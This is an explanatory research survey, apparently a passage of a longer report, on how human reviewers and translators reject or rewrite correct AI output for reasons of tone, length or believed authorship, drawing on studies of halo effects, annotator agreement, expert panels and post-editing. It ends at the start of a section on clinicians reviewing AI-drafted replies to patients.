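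The evidence that a confident tone helps wrong answers get accepted is therefore stronger than the evidence that a hesitant tone gets correct answers rejected. Two experiments found that people scrutinize wrong answers less when the tone is confident. The evidence on hesitant tone comes mainly from the older experiment, whose results have another good explanation. Neither experiment tested bluntness, which is what the employee dislikes in "You have 30 days from delivery." That reply is, if anything, confident, and these results suggest that its tone should make people less likely to question the facts.

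### The swapped-answer test

The clearest sign of a halo effect in reviews of AI answers comes from an attention check by Hosking and colleagues. In some pairs, they replaced one answer with the same model's answer to a different request. For example, someone who asked for a sloe gin recipe might get instructions for descaling a kettle. Those instructions are useless to the person asking, but the swap doesn't make them any less true.

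The crowd workers gave the swapped answer the lower rating over 97% of the time. They correctly marked these answers as irrelevant and were no more likely to call them repetitive or badly formatted, but they were more likely to mark them as factually wrong and self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the workers formed a poor first impression and then expected to find errors of every kind.

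Some workers may have reported extra factual errors because they judged the facts against the request, despite their instructions. For example, if the request is for a description of one kettle and the answer describes another, "holds two litres" may be false of the kettle in the request. But whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the request, so the extra contradictions that workers reported are better evidence of a halo effect.

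The halo effect changed readers' judgments of factual accuracy, which takes work to check, but not their judgments of repetition, which is easy to see. Attribute substitution predicts this pattern.

An answer to the wrong question triggered the halo effect in this test, and that is a much more serious fault than a missing greeting or a curt sentence. The test shows that a bad impression can affect judgements of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether disliking the tone of a relevant answer is enough to do so.

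### Labels that name the author

If an experimenter changes only the named author of an answer and the accuracy ratings change, the text can't be the reason. The effect of the author's name matters for review at work because people who check AI drafts nearly always know that an AI system wrote them.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people in two studies the same four exchanges between a patient and an online adviser, on subjects such as giving up smoking and acid reflux. One group read that a physician had written the advice, another that an AI system had, and a third that a physician had worked with AI. ChatGPT had drafted all the advice, and a physician had edited and checked it.

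In the first study, people who saw the AI label rated the advice 0.28 standard deviations less reliable than people who saw the physician label did, and less empathetic by about the same amount. The joint label of AI and physician scored no better than AI alone. In the second study, both AI labels also made people less willing to follow the advice. The effects were small, but the advice was medically accurate under every label, so the lower reliability ratings were a mistake about its content.

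The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand. Reis and colleagues take this as a sign that the label had no general halo effect, which would have lowered all the ratings. The pattern seems to reflect a more specific belief that AI systems are unreliable and cold. Such a belief can be reasonable before reading an answer, but it becomes a problem when it outweighs the answer's content, for example when a reviewer who has the right reference open still marks a correct answer down.

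Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, varied both the text and the label. They took 65 health questions from an online forum, each with a physician's answer and one from ChatGPT, and told participants either the true author or the wrong one. The 1,454 people in the final sample each rated one answer from 1 to 5. Trust in ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.94 when they were labeled as a physician's and 3.58 when labeled as a chatbot's. Trust in the physicians' answers averaged 3.12 and 2.76 under the same two labels. Trust was 0.36 points higher with the physician label for either kind of text, and 0.82 points higher for ChatGPT's text than for the physicians' under either label.

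The texts differed partly in manner. Research assistants who didn't know who had written each answer found that ChatGPT's contained more reassurance and more acknowledgement of the patient's feelings, and that the physicians' seemed far more hurried. Physicians who were correct but curt may have lost trust for this reason. But the participants couldn't check the medical advice, and Ruben and colleagues didn't compare the answers for accuracy, so ChatGPT's higher ratings may also reflect better advice. The effect of the label is also uncertain, because the final sample included only people who remembered their label correctly. It had 978 people with a physician label but only 476 with a chatbot label, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

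Accuracy matters little when people compare literary styles. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one dull story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write versions in 30 of the styles and asked 556 people whether Queneau's version or GPT-4's matched each style better. Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. With true labels this fell to 47.8%, and swapping the labels raised it by 13.7 percentage points, to 61.5%.

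Thirteen AI models did the same task, and their choices shifted by 34.3 points with the labels. The explanations they had to give often reversed as well. In a science-fiction version, one model praised Queneau's invented words when the text carried his name and called them excessive when it was labeled as AI-written. An LLM judge's complaint about style may therefore reflect the supposed author more than the text.

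One of the 30 styles required the writer to avoid the letter "e", a rule anybody could check. The published English translation of Queneau's version obeyed it, and GPT-4's version broke it nine times. Only 6 of the 33 people who saw GPT-4's version labeled as human-written chose it, compared with 12 of the 31 who saw the true label. The numbers are too small to show that the false label made people stricter, but they show no sign of the usual preference for text labeled as human-written. The AI judges did show that preference, choosing GPT-4's version 64% of the time when it was labeled as human-written and 29% of the time under its true label.

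Labels may also affect how much people rewrite. Cao and Zhou (2026), in *Human or machine?*, gave 60 master's students in translation two Chinese translations of English texts, one by a person and one by an AI system. Half the students saw the true labels and half saw them swapped. The students rated translations labeled as AI lower in quality and revised them more heavily. At work, this distrust would add editing time. But the study used only two texts, so the result might not hold for others, and some of the revisions may have fixed real faults.

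Other experiments have found little or no penalty for labeling text as AI-written. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), messages were about equally persuasive when they were attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a policy expert, or left unlabeled. *Man vs. machine* (2026), an experiment with research blog posts in eleven countries, found that readers did not distrust text when they learned that AI had written it. Even in the medical experiments by Reis and colleagues, people were about as likely to save a link to the advice service when they thought it was an AI chatbot (18.5%) as when they thought it was staffed by physicians (19.3%).

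The penalty for an AI label is probably real but small for medical advice and literary writing, and it doesn't always change what people do. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), people found advice more credible from a nurse than from an AI system, but whether the advice matched their intuitions mattered more. Readers who are surprised by a correct answer may therefore be more likely to reject it for its content than for its label.

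### Why the experiments give no rate for real work

To estimate how many rejections an experimental effect would cause at work, we need to know how often the same conditions arise there. Suppose a blunt tone makes an employee 10 percentage points more likely to reject a correct draft. The tone then causes 5 extra rejections per 1,000 correct drafts if 5% of a shop's correct drafts are blunt, and 50 if half are. The experiments could at most estimate the size of the effect, and none of them measured bluntness.

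The experimenters also chose how many answers would be wrong, and made the flaws more severe than they would be in a working system. Half of Wu and Aji's 12 kinds of answer contained factual errors, and no developer would tell a customer-service system to sound unfamiliar with its subject. Most of the judges also faced no consequences for choosing badly. A doctor who has to sign a letter may reject fewer correct drafts because she checks the facts, or more because she cares about the wording, so it is unclear whether the experiments overstate or understate how often correct answers are rejected in practice.

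Ratings from ordinary conversations avoid some of these problems. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 29,347 ratings from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 participants wrote their own prompts and scored the replies of up to four models out of 100. In an earlier survey, the participants had rated the importance of seven qualities, giving factual, informative answers an average of 89 out of 100. Yet their scores for the replies were related at least as closely to length, formatting and refusal wording, which the survey hadn't mentioned, as to the text measures designed to represent the seven qualities.

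Scores also reflected individual taste. People whose written comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, even when they had made the comment in an earlier conversation. This is consistent with reviewers comparing each answer with the one they wanted.

Nobody had rewritten the same reply in several styles, so the longer replies may have scored well because they were more useful. The measure of factual quality was also computed from the reply's text, without checking whether the reply was true. A low score could therefore mean that someone disliked a correct reply or noticed that a reply was wrong.

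To get a rate, the shop would have to draw a random sample of the drafts its employees review in a normal week and have someone check the facts without seeing the employees' verdicts. It would then have to ask the employees why they rejected each correct draft and compare their reasons with the returns policy and the style guide.

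## What disagreement among reviewers shows

If two employees at a shop have reviewed the same drafts, their disagreements can reveal verdicts that weren't about accuracy. Looking at those disagreements takes less time than checking the facts in a random sample of drafts.

Suppose both employees compare "You have 30 days from delivery" with a longer reply that gives the same deadline, thanks the customer for her order and hopes she finds a pair she loves. One picks the short reply and the other picks the long one. Both know the returns policy, so they would have called a tie if they had judged only accuracy. Each must have chosen for another reason, probably length or tone. If the long reply had given the wrong deadline, the employee who picked the short one might have been judging accuracy, but an employee who picked the long one for its warmth would not have been. So when competent reviewers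 disagree about a pair because of length or format, at least one of them wasn't judging accuracy.

This argument depends on knowing why reviewers disagreed. One reviewer may simply have missed a mistake, or the reviewers may have had no settled preference. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which analysed how annotators read pairs of answers, found more disagreement among those who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice, so some splits are probably close calls.

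Agreement proves even less. Two employees who both hate bluntness will agree to reject a correct reply.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose the two employees each accept or reject the same 100 drafts.

| | Second employee accepts | Second employee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First employee accepts** | 70 | 10 |
| **First employee rejects** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 drafts, which sounds good. But each of them accepts 80% of drafts, so they would often agree even if they decided at random. By chance, they would both accept 64 drafts (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4 (0.2 × 0.2), and so agree on 68. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

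kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. The employees disagree on 20% of drafts, and chance would produce about 32%:

alpha = 1 − 0.20 / 0.32 = 0.375

A small correction for sample size raises alpha to 0.38. Researchers often prefer alpha because it works with more than two reviewers, and with reviewers who each saw only some of the answers. It can also count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, which can change the result a lot. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people rated the correctness of 43 items from a test of a policy chatbot for students. Alpha with credit for near misses was 0.687, while a version of kappa without that credit was 0.519.

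Kappa and alpha can both be low despite high agreement when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If two employees review 100 drafts and each rejects five that the other accepts, they agree on 90%, but kappa is slightly below zero because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people who graded students' answers were unanimous on 93% of them for one criterion, but alpha was only 0.15. A low figure can therefore mean either that reviewers judge differently or that the answers differed little on what was being judged.

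### Why annotators pick different winners

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two sets of preference data. For MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of AI answers and either called a tie or marked one answer as slightly or significantly better. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues converted these ratings into preferences, treating a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

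A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every verdict was a tie or a slight preference. 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, one annotator significantly preferred the first answer and another significantly preferred the second. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large gaps more heavily, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

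The researchers took 100 pairs from each dataset on which reviewers had disagreed and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
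| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because one disagreement can have several causes. Adding the MultiPref figures for length and format to get 58% could therefore count some disagreements twice. The last row shows that the researchers saw no error behind 86% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 76% of those in HelpSteer2.

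These are shares of the disagreements, not of all reviews. Reviewers disagreed on 39% of MultiPref pairs, and length played a part in 38% of those disagreements, or about 15% of all pairs. The equivalent figure for HelpSteer2 is about 11%. With samples this small, either estimate could easily be off by several percentage points.

The coding probably understates errors. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the answers, without asking the annotators why they chose as they did. In one pair, about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other 53. That difference is obvious, but a false statement halfway through the long answer would be easy to miss. The researchers acknowledge that errors can be hard to detect. They also coded the pairs themselves, and agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa 0.59 and 0.58).

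A preference about length can also be a judgement about the reader. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, compared the style of AI-written mathematical proofs only where both proofs were correct. They note that a short proof may be ideal for an expert, who can supply the missing steps, but unhelpful for a student. If one reviewer has the expert in mind and another the student, they will pick different proofs, and each will be right about that reader. The test for substance would count both choices as more than taste, even though neither is about accuracy. Naming the intended reader on the review form would remove this kind of disagreement.

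*HelpSteer2* (2024) found that clearer instructions improve agreement. Annotators rated five qualities of each answer, using guidelines that the researchers clarified as the work went on. Kappa, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.472 to 0.715 for correctness and from 0.342 to 0.536 for verbosity. Some of the original disagreement was evidently about what the rating form meant. Even with the better guidelines, annotators agreed more about correctness than about verbosity, complexity (0.416) or coherence (0.387).

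The splits among annotators show that one annotator's choice is often a poor guide to another's, even though reward models trained on such data tend to predict a clear winner. The splits don't show how often preference leads annotators to reject correct answers, because Zhang and colleagues didn't restrict their analysis to correct answers.

### A panel that agreed on correctness but not on tone

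Crowd workers might disagree because they lack expertise, so panels of experts are a useful check. *COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) tests a feature of a Dutch diary app for cancer patients and survivors. Users record their sleep, mood and activities, and a language model turns these records into lifestyle advice. Six specialists from a cancer-information service reviewed 50 pieces of advice, with two specialists reviewing each piece. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the advice was correct and had the right tone and length. Nineteen users rated their own advice.

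| | Experts' average | Agreement among experts (alpha) | Users' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.02 | 0.602 | Not asked |
| Tone | 3.73 | 0.150 | 4.32 |
| Length | 4.00 | 0.272 | 4.16 |

The experts agreed moderately about correctness and hardly at all about tone. If the app had required an expert to approve the tone of each message, approval would have depended heavily on which expert reviewed it.

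The low agreement on length may be partly due to the statistical oddity described above, since the experts rated most answers about a 4 and their ratings varied little. That doesn't explain the low agreement on tone, because tone ratings varied almost as much as correctness ratings (their standard deviations were 0.75 and 0.84). The experts gave their high and low tone ratings to different answers.

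The experts' comments suggest that some objections were about taste and others about substance. About a quarter of the 79 comments raised concerns about tone and language, for example that the advice was condescending or too direct. Some experts disliked exclamation marks and motivational phrases. But 22 comments warned that the Dutch was harder than B1, an intermediate level, which is an objection to substance if patients can't understand the advice.

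Users rated the tone higher on average than the experts did and found the advice easy to follow. This is only weak evidence that the experts were too fussy, because the two groups rated different sets of answers and there were only 19 users. Ng and colleagues also suspect that these users were better educated than the patients whom the specialists usually advise, so the experts may have been wrong about the people in the study but right about other patients.

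The experts' agreement on correctness also calls for caution. For privacy reasons, they couldn't see the diaries, so they judged only the general advice. Two developers checked 66 of the model's claims about the diaries and found that 21% didn't match the data. Two experts could therefore agree that a message was correct when it misreported how the patient had slept. The experts' average correctness ratings also ranged from 2.75 to 4.88, and each expert saw only some of the answers. If two strict experts happened to rate the same answers, alpha would rise even if those answers were no worse than the rest.

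### A panel that agreed on the winner but not on the errors

A German study, *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), seems to show the opposite pattern. It used 70 questions about medicines that healthcare professionals had sent to a hospital's advice service in 2023. Three doctors, with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience, compared the service's original answers with answers from ChatGPT 3.5.

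| Question to the three doctors | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Which answer is better? | 0.943 |
| How good is the information, from 1 to 5? | 0.789 |
| Does the answer contain anything factually wrong? | 0.486 |
| How good is the language, from 1 to 5? | −0.160 |

The German doctors agreed almost perfectly about which answer was better and much less about which answers contained errors. The contrast with the Dutch panel arises largely because Ng and colleagues never asked their experts to choose the better answer. On the questions that both panels answered, the results are similar, with middling agreement about correctness and poor agreement about style. The German doctors' agreement about language was below chance, which can happen when one reviewer is consistently stricter than the others. The most experienced doctor gave the language of ChatGPT's answers a median score of 3, while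 the other two gave it medians of 4 and 5.

The doctors could agree on which answers were better because the answers differed so much in quality. Each of the three gave the service's answers a median of 5 for information and ChatGPT's a median of 2. They preferred the service's answer in 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 cases.

The doctors could have made most of these choices without finding the same errors, or any errors. The doctor with four years' experience preferred the service's answer 68 times but reported factual errors in only 23 of ChatGPT's answers, so this doctor rejected at least 45 ChatGPT answers without reporting a factual error in them. These rejections aren't evidence of taste, because the rating for information also covered completeness and usefulness, and an answer with no factual errors can still fail to address the patient's problem.

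Finding errors takes more knowledge. The most experienced doctor reported errors in 39 of ChatGPT's answers, and the other two in 32 and 23. The doctors sometimes counted missing information as an error, so they may have disagreed partly about what the term covered. They agreed on about 80% of verdicts, although their alpha was only 0.486.

The alpha of 0.943 also depends on how the choices are counted. It matches the value obtained by counting each of the 140 answers separately as "chosen" or "not chosen". If each pair counts as one verdict for either the service or ChatGPT, the same choices give an alpha of about −0.01, because the service won so often that chance alone would produce near-total agreement. The doctors were unanimous on 67 of the 70 pairs, which describes their agreement more clearly than either alpha.

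Shared bias may have contributed to the doctors' agreement. The answers were unlabelled, but the three doctors, who were also co-authors of the study, recognised ChatGPT's in at least 69 of the 70 cases, so a shared distrust of AI could also have led them to agree. Today's models write much better answers than ChatGPT 3.5 did, so a repeat of the study would probably produce closer comparisons and more disagreement about which answer is better.

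The Dutch results suggest that experts who largely agree about the facts may still reject different answers because of tone, so one expert's objection to tone is weak evidence that an answer needs rewriting. The German results suggest that high agreement on an overall verdict doesn't establish that reviewers agree about accuracy. A company that reports only agreement on the verdict could miss that its reviewers noticed different mistakes.

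### Experts with different standards of correctness

Experts sometimes disagree about correctness too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to messages about problems such as psychosis, self-harm and eating disorders. They had detailed descriptions of each score and had trained together for 90 minutes, but alpha was only 0.067 for correctness, defined as conformity with clinical evidence, and −0.024 for empathy.

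Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed for reasons other than carelessness. One asked first whether an answer could hurt somebody. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never seek help. The third wanted the model to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5 for how well they handled the model's limits, including 96% of the answers that the first psychiatrist gave a 4.

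This weakens the argument that when competent reviewers disagree, the verdict must be about style. The argument works for the shoe reply because the returns policy determines the correct answer. No similar document determines how an AI system should answer someone who is thinking about suicide, so two psychiatrists can disagree while both are trying to judge substance. Even a cold tone could affect whether the person gets help.

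The psychiatrists also disagreed less than one would expect from the alphas. On answers about suicide, where they differed more than on most other subjects, a rating was on average about 0.6 points from the mean of the three psychiatrists' ratings. A difference of that size could still decide whether an answer passes, but a written rule would settle some of these cases. For example, if a hospital required every answer to state that it came from an AI, all three psychiatrists could check for that statement.

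### Are objections to pleasantries a matter of taste?

Even when people disagree about tone, most of them may still lean one way. In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) examined how human an answer sounds, which is one aspect of tone, in more than 400,000 examples from datasets of people's preferences and chatbot use. Their measure uses an older language model, GPT-2, to calculate whether a text is more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said". For example, "Hello!" scores as human-like, but a piece of computer code does not.

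In all five preference datasets, the answers people preferred scored 1% to 4% lower for human-likeness, on average, than the ones they rejected. These percentages are differences in average score, not the share of people who preferred the less human-like answer. The exception was greetings, where the preferred answers were slightly more human-like, although that difference could be due to chance.

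Some of this preference is clearly about lost information. When a user asked how to make some code run asynchronously, the losing answer began "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the winning one went straight into several ways of doing it. But the two answers came from different models, and the winner may have been preferred because its model was better at programming. Most of the comparisons are also between different models, so they can't isolate the effect of a pleasantry.

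Cheng and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They trained a version of one model to sound less human, then had three annotators compare its answers with the original model's on each of 500 prompts. The annotators preferred the less human-like version for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could easily be chance. The retrained model's answers also tended to be more informative, so even this test didn't isolate the effect of tone. Any dislike of the human-like tone must therefore be fairly weak, at least on average.

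The annotators' comments suggest several objections to pleasantries. Some found the plainer answers "less wordy" and more detailed. That objection is about substance if a pleasantry replaces useful detail, but if "Happy to help!" merely precedes the same complete answer, the reader loses only a second or two. Others objected to an AI system apologising or pretending to care. This could be a matter of taste, or a reasonable complaint that the words are untrue and might mislead somebody about what the system is.

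An employee who adds a cheerful greeting to the shoe reply can't assume customers will like it better, though people may want more warmth from a shop than from a general chatbot. Some annotators praised the original model's answers as "friendly" and "personable", while others found them "too friendly". In the one dataset where Cheng and colleagues compared people by age, gender, race and familiarity with AI, none of these explained who preferred the more human-like answers.

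## Translators who revise correct machine translations

Translation researchers were counting corrections based on taste well before people reviewed chatbot answers. Translators post-edit when they correct a machine's output and revise when they correct a colleague's translation. In both cases, a researcher can compare the translation before and after the changes with the source text and judge whether each change was necessary. This is much harder when a reviewer only clicks "reject".

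Most of the counts come from older translation systems, which made far more mistakes than current models. The counts are therefore better evidence of how translators treat correct wording than of how many edits would be unnecessary today.

### How researchers class an edit

In *Translating the post-editor*, de Almeida (2013) classified a change as essential if the sentence would otherwise be ungrammatical or would leave out or add information, and as preferential if the sentence was already grammatical, intelligible and accurate. She also counted the errors translators introduced and the essential changes they failed to make.

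In one of her examples, a machine translated "The exact protocol depends on your hardware" as "Le moment exact protocole dépend de votre matériel", adding a stray "moment". The post-edited version was "Le protocole précis dépend de votre matériel". The first two rows below describe that edit, and the other two are invented.

| Class | What the translator does |
|---|---|
| Essential change | Deletes "moment" and puts the adjective after "protocole" |
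| Preferential change | Replaces "exact" with "précis" ("precise") |
| Introduced error | Changes "dépend" to "dépendent", a plural verb with a singular subject |
| Essential change missed | Leaves "moment" in |

Replacing "exact" with "précis" doesn't change the meaning for the reader, so it is a matter of taste unless the client's glossary requires one of the words. But if the sentence needed correcting anyway, the translator hasn't rejected a correct translation. Counting preferential changes therefore doesn't show how often translators reject correct translations because of preference.

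### How much translators change without need

De Almeida recruited ten translators into French and ten into Brazilian Portuguese, but lost the data for two of the French group because of technical faults. The other 18 post-edited 1,008 words of software documentation translated by Moses, a statistical system of a kind that neural networks have since replaced. On average, they made 147 essential changes and 45 preferential ones, and introduced about 12 errors. Preferential changes made up roughly 22% of their edits and occurred about once every 22 words. The translators also missed about 32 essential changes on average.

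The 18 translators each made between 9 and 95 preferential changes. The one who made 95 was the only one who disagreed, in a questionnaire beforehand, that machine translation can help translators. The one who made 9 missed 60 essential changes, more than anyone else, while another made 52 preferential changes and missed only 9 essential ones. Translators who made more preferential changes tended to miss fewer essential ones (a correlation of about −0.37). This could be chance in such a small group, but some unnecessary edits may be a by-product of close reading.

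Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, analysed a pilot study in which five translation students corrected a Finnish version of a 385-word BBC page about sending in material. A rule-based, a statistical and a neural system had each translated a third of the sentences. The students were asked to fix meaning and grammar, and to change a sentence's structure only if the meaning was wrong or unclear. For every edited word, Koponen and Salmi then judged whether the result was correct and whether the edit was necessary.

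| Result of the edit | Necessary | Unnecessary | Partly necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 377 | 235 | 8 |
| Incorrect | 20 | 36 | 3 |

Of the 679 edits, 235 (34.6%) were unnecessary but harmless. Another 36 put errors into correct passages, which brings the unnecessary share to 40%.

About 80% of the changes to word order and 70% of the deletions were unnecessary, but 84% of the insertions were needed. Finnish word order is fairly free, and Finnish sentences can often omit the word for "I" or "you", so the students were mostly choosing between correct options. But about one deletion in ten removed information that the reader needed, as an employee does by softening "You have 30 days" to "usually about 30 days".

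Neither study measured how often translators change a sentence that needs no correction. An experiment that Nitzke and Gros (2020) describe in *Translation Revision and Post-editing* comes closer. In 2016, Mellinger and Shreve gave nine participants sentences to translate, some with suggestions from a translation memory (a database of earlier translations), and told them to leave a suggestion alone if it needed no change. Participants still changed 60% of the suggestions that were already correct for the sentence, not much less than the 74% they changed of those that did need work.

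Each participant saw only seven suggestions that matched the sentence exactly, so the 60% comes from at most 63 cases. It is still the closest figure here to a false rejection rate. Mellinger and Shreve argue that translators already have their own version in mind and change the suggestion to match it. This supports the idea that reviewers compare a draft with the answer they would have written. Nitzke and Gros expect the same in post-editing and revision, and point out that the extra work takes time and costs money.

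### Experience

De Almeida's figures weakly suggest that long experience makes translators better at leaving an adequate sentence alone, rather than more attached to their own wording. The number of preferential changes had a correlation of −0.19 with years of translating and −0.31 with years of post-editing, though with 18 people either figure could easily be due to chance. The translator with 30 years' experience made 27 preferential changes, and the one who made 95 had been translating for four years.

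*Investigating post-editing*, a study of English-to-Greek translation, cites earlier research suggesting that novices are more positive about machine translation and better suited to post-editing. But translators who are better suited to post-editing don't necessarily make fewer unnecessary edits, so this isn't good evidence that experience increases overcorrection.

### Whether the translator thinks a machine wrote it

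If translators overcorrect because they distrust machines, they should edit a text more heavily when they think a machine produced it. *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality* (Li and Daems, 2025) examined this with 16 master's students in China. Each student revised two short English translations, one of a news text and one of a literary text. DeepL, a neural system, had translated one and an undergraduate the other. The researchers matched the drafts for the number and severity of errors and asked the students to guess the source of each.

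Each revision's score was the number of errors corrected minus the number introduced, divided by the number in the draft, with serious errors counting double. For the news text that the undergraduate had translated, the four students who correctly guessed that a person had translated it averaged 0.20, and the four who thought it was machine output averaged 0.04. For DeepL's news text, the seven students who correctly guessed that it was machine output averaged 0.20, and the one who thought a person had translated it scored 0.29. Students therefore seem to have revised news better when they believed a person had translated it. For DeepL's literary text, belief made almost no difference (0.30 against 0.29).

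These groups are tiny, and nobody assigned the beliefs, so a student who reads closely might both guess differently and revise differently. The score also leaves out harmless rewrites, so it can't show whether belief affects the number of preferential changes. Li and Daems did count unnecessary changes separately and found the most in the news text that the undergraduate had translated, so students overcorrect human translations too.

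Two experiments that controlled whether people believed a translation came from a machine or a person had opposite results. Cao and Zhou's students, described earlier, revised translations more heavily when they were labelled as AI output. But Li and Daems summarise a 2020 experiment by Daems and Macken in which professional translators made the most changes to machine output when they wrongly thought a person had written it. Those revisions also improved the text most, so heavier editing isn't always overcorrection.

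Translators may make a larger share of their edits for taste once the errors have been fixed. Li and Daems cite a 2022 study of a literary text that was machine translated, post-edited and then revised. The post-editing mostly corrected the machine's errors, while the revision mostly made preferential changes, such as adjusting the style or making connections more explicit. In a literary text, some of those changes may have improved the translation.

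### More idiomatic machine output

Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, used GPT-5, a much more recent system, to translate a 594-word British newspaper editorial into French twice. One prompt asked only for a translation, and the other asked for varied, natural-sounding French that didn't imitate English constructions. Six master's students post-edited each version. They were told to do a full post-edit, so they had more freedom to improve the style than the students in the Finnish pilot.

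Two experienced translators agreed on a list of errors in each draft, then separately classified every edit. The published edit totals include errors that the students left unchanged, but the counts below exclude them.

| | Plain version | Idiomatic version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Average share of errors missed | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Average share of errors fully corrected | 30.6% | 15.2% |
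| Edits made, first annotator's count | 210 | 133 |
| Edits made, second annotator's count | 219 | 124 |
| Unnecessary edits, first annotator | 37 | 46 |
| Unnecessary edits, second annotator | 57 | 31 |

The students made far fewer edits to the idiomatic version but missed more of its errors. For example, the editorial mentioned a war that had "horrified European populations". The idiomatic translation left out "European", describing a war that had deeply shocked "les opinions publiques" (public opinion), and three of the six students didn't restore the word.

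Scourneau and De Faria Pires suspect that the fluent French made students too trusting. But the two drafts contained different errors, and the annotators considered some of those in the idiomatic draft more serious, so its errors may have been harder to spot or fix. One group may also have been more careful than the other. Either way, a low number of edits did not reliably show that the translation was correct.

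### Who decides that an edit was unnecessary

In the last two rows of the table, the first annotator counted more unnecessary edits in the idiomatic version than in the plain one, while the second counted barely half as many in the idiomatic version as in the plain one. The results therefore don't show whether more natural machine output leads to more overcorrection or less.

The annotators found similar numbers of unnecessary edits overall, 83 and 88, but these totals hide disagreements about individual edits. In one student's text, the first annotator found none and the second found five. Scourneau and De Faria Pires explain that one annotator sometimes called an edit unnecessary when the other called it an improvement or a new error.

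The older counts were checked less thoroughly. De Almeida classified all the edits herself, in three passes at least a month apart. Two other language professionals reviewed about 5% of the segments and agreed with her, but she acknowledges that they might have disagreed about some of the rest. She cites a 2012 study in which reviewers disagreed on 27% of segments.

Koponen and Salmi discussed unclear cases until they agreed, and they describe the rules they used, which affect the result. For example, English has one "you", while Finnish has a singular and a plural that is also the polite form. The machine translation switched between the two. If a student made them consistent, Koponen and Salmi counted the edits as unnecessary, because the task was only to fix meaning and grammar. They acknowledge that consistency would matter more in a full post-edit. A BBC editor might well refuse to publish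 a page that keeps changing how it addresses the reader.

Their total also depends on what they treat as one edit. Replacing a Finnish verb can force changes to the endings of the nouns that go with it. Koponen and Salmi counted those changes as unnecessary too if another verb would have avoided them, so replacing one verb as a matter of taste could add several edits to the total. The 40% is a share of edited words, so the share of unnecessary decisions may be lower.

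### What "do not over-edit" achieves

Translators who post-edit are commonly instructed not to over-edit, and the studies show that they make unnecessary edits anyway. None of these researchers gave the instruction to some translators and withheld it from others, so the studies don't show how many more such edits they would make without it.

De Almeida told translators to make as few edits as possible, to avoid purely stylistic changes and not to replace correct words with synonyms. The French group was even given the sentence about the protocol, with a note that changing "exact" to "précis" was unnecessary. The translators still made 45 preferential changes on average. Li and Daems also told their students to keep as much of the draft as possible, but the students still rewrote correct passages.

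Vague instructions may be part of the problem. Koponen and Salmi cite a 2014 study of three trainees who understood the guidelines on grammar and meaning but interpreted the style guidelines differently. The trainees said afterwards that they had spent a lot of time on unnecessary stylistic changes. Nitzke and Gros also doubt that telling translators to "avoid over-editing" helps much, because the idea is abstract and translators may find it hard to lower their usual standards.

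A stricter instruction could also leave more errors in the text. De Almeida told her translators to leave a passage unchanged if they couldn't quickly think of an improvement, so they may have missed some essential changes because they followed that instruction. In the Finnish pilot, the student who edited least had the highest share of correct and necessary edits (64%) but also accounted for more than half of the necessary edits that the group missed. A fair test of the instruction would count both the unnecessary edits it prevents and the errors it causes translators to leave in place.

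## Clinicians who review AI drafts of replies to patients

Clinicians who edit an AI-drafted reply to a patient work from the patient's message, the medical record and what they remember about the patient. Because there is no source text, it is harder than in translation to tell whether an edit was necessary. But these clinicians sign the reply, and a real patient reads it.

### From message to reply

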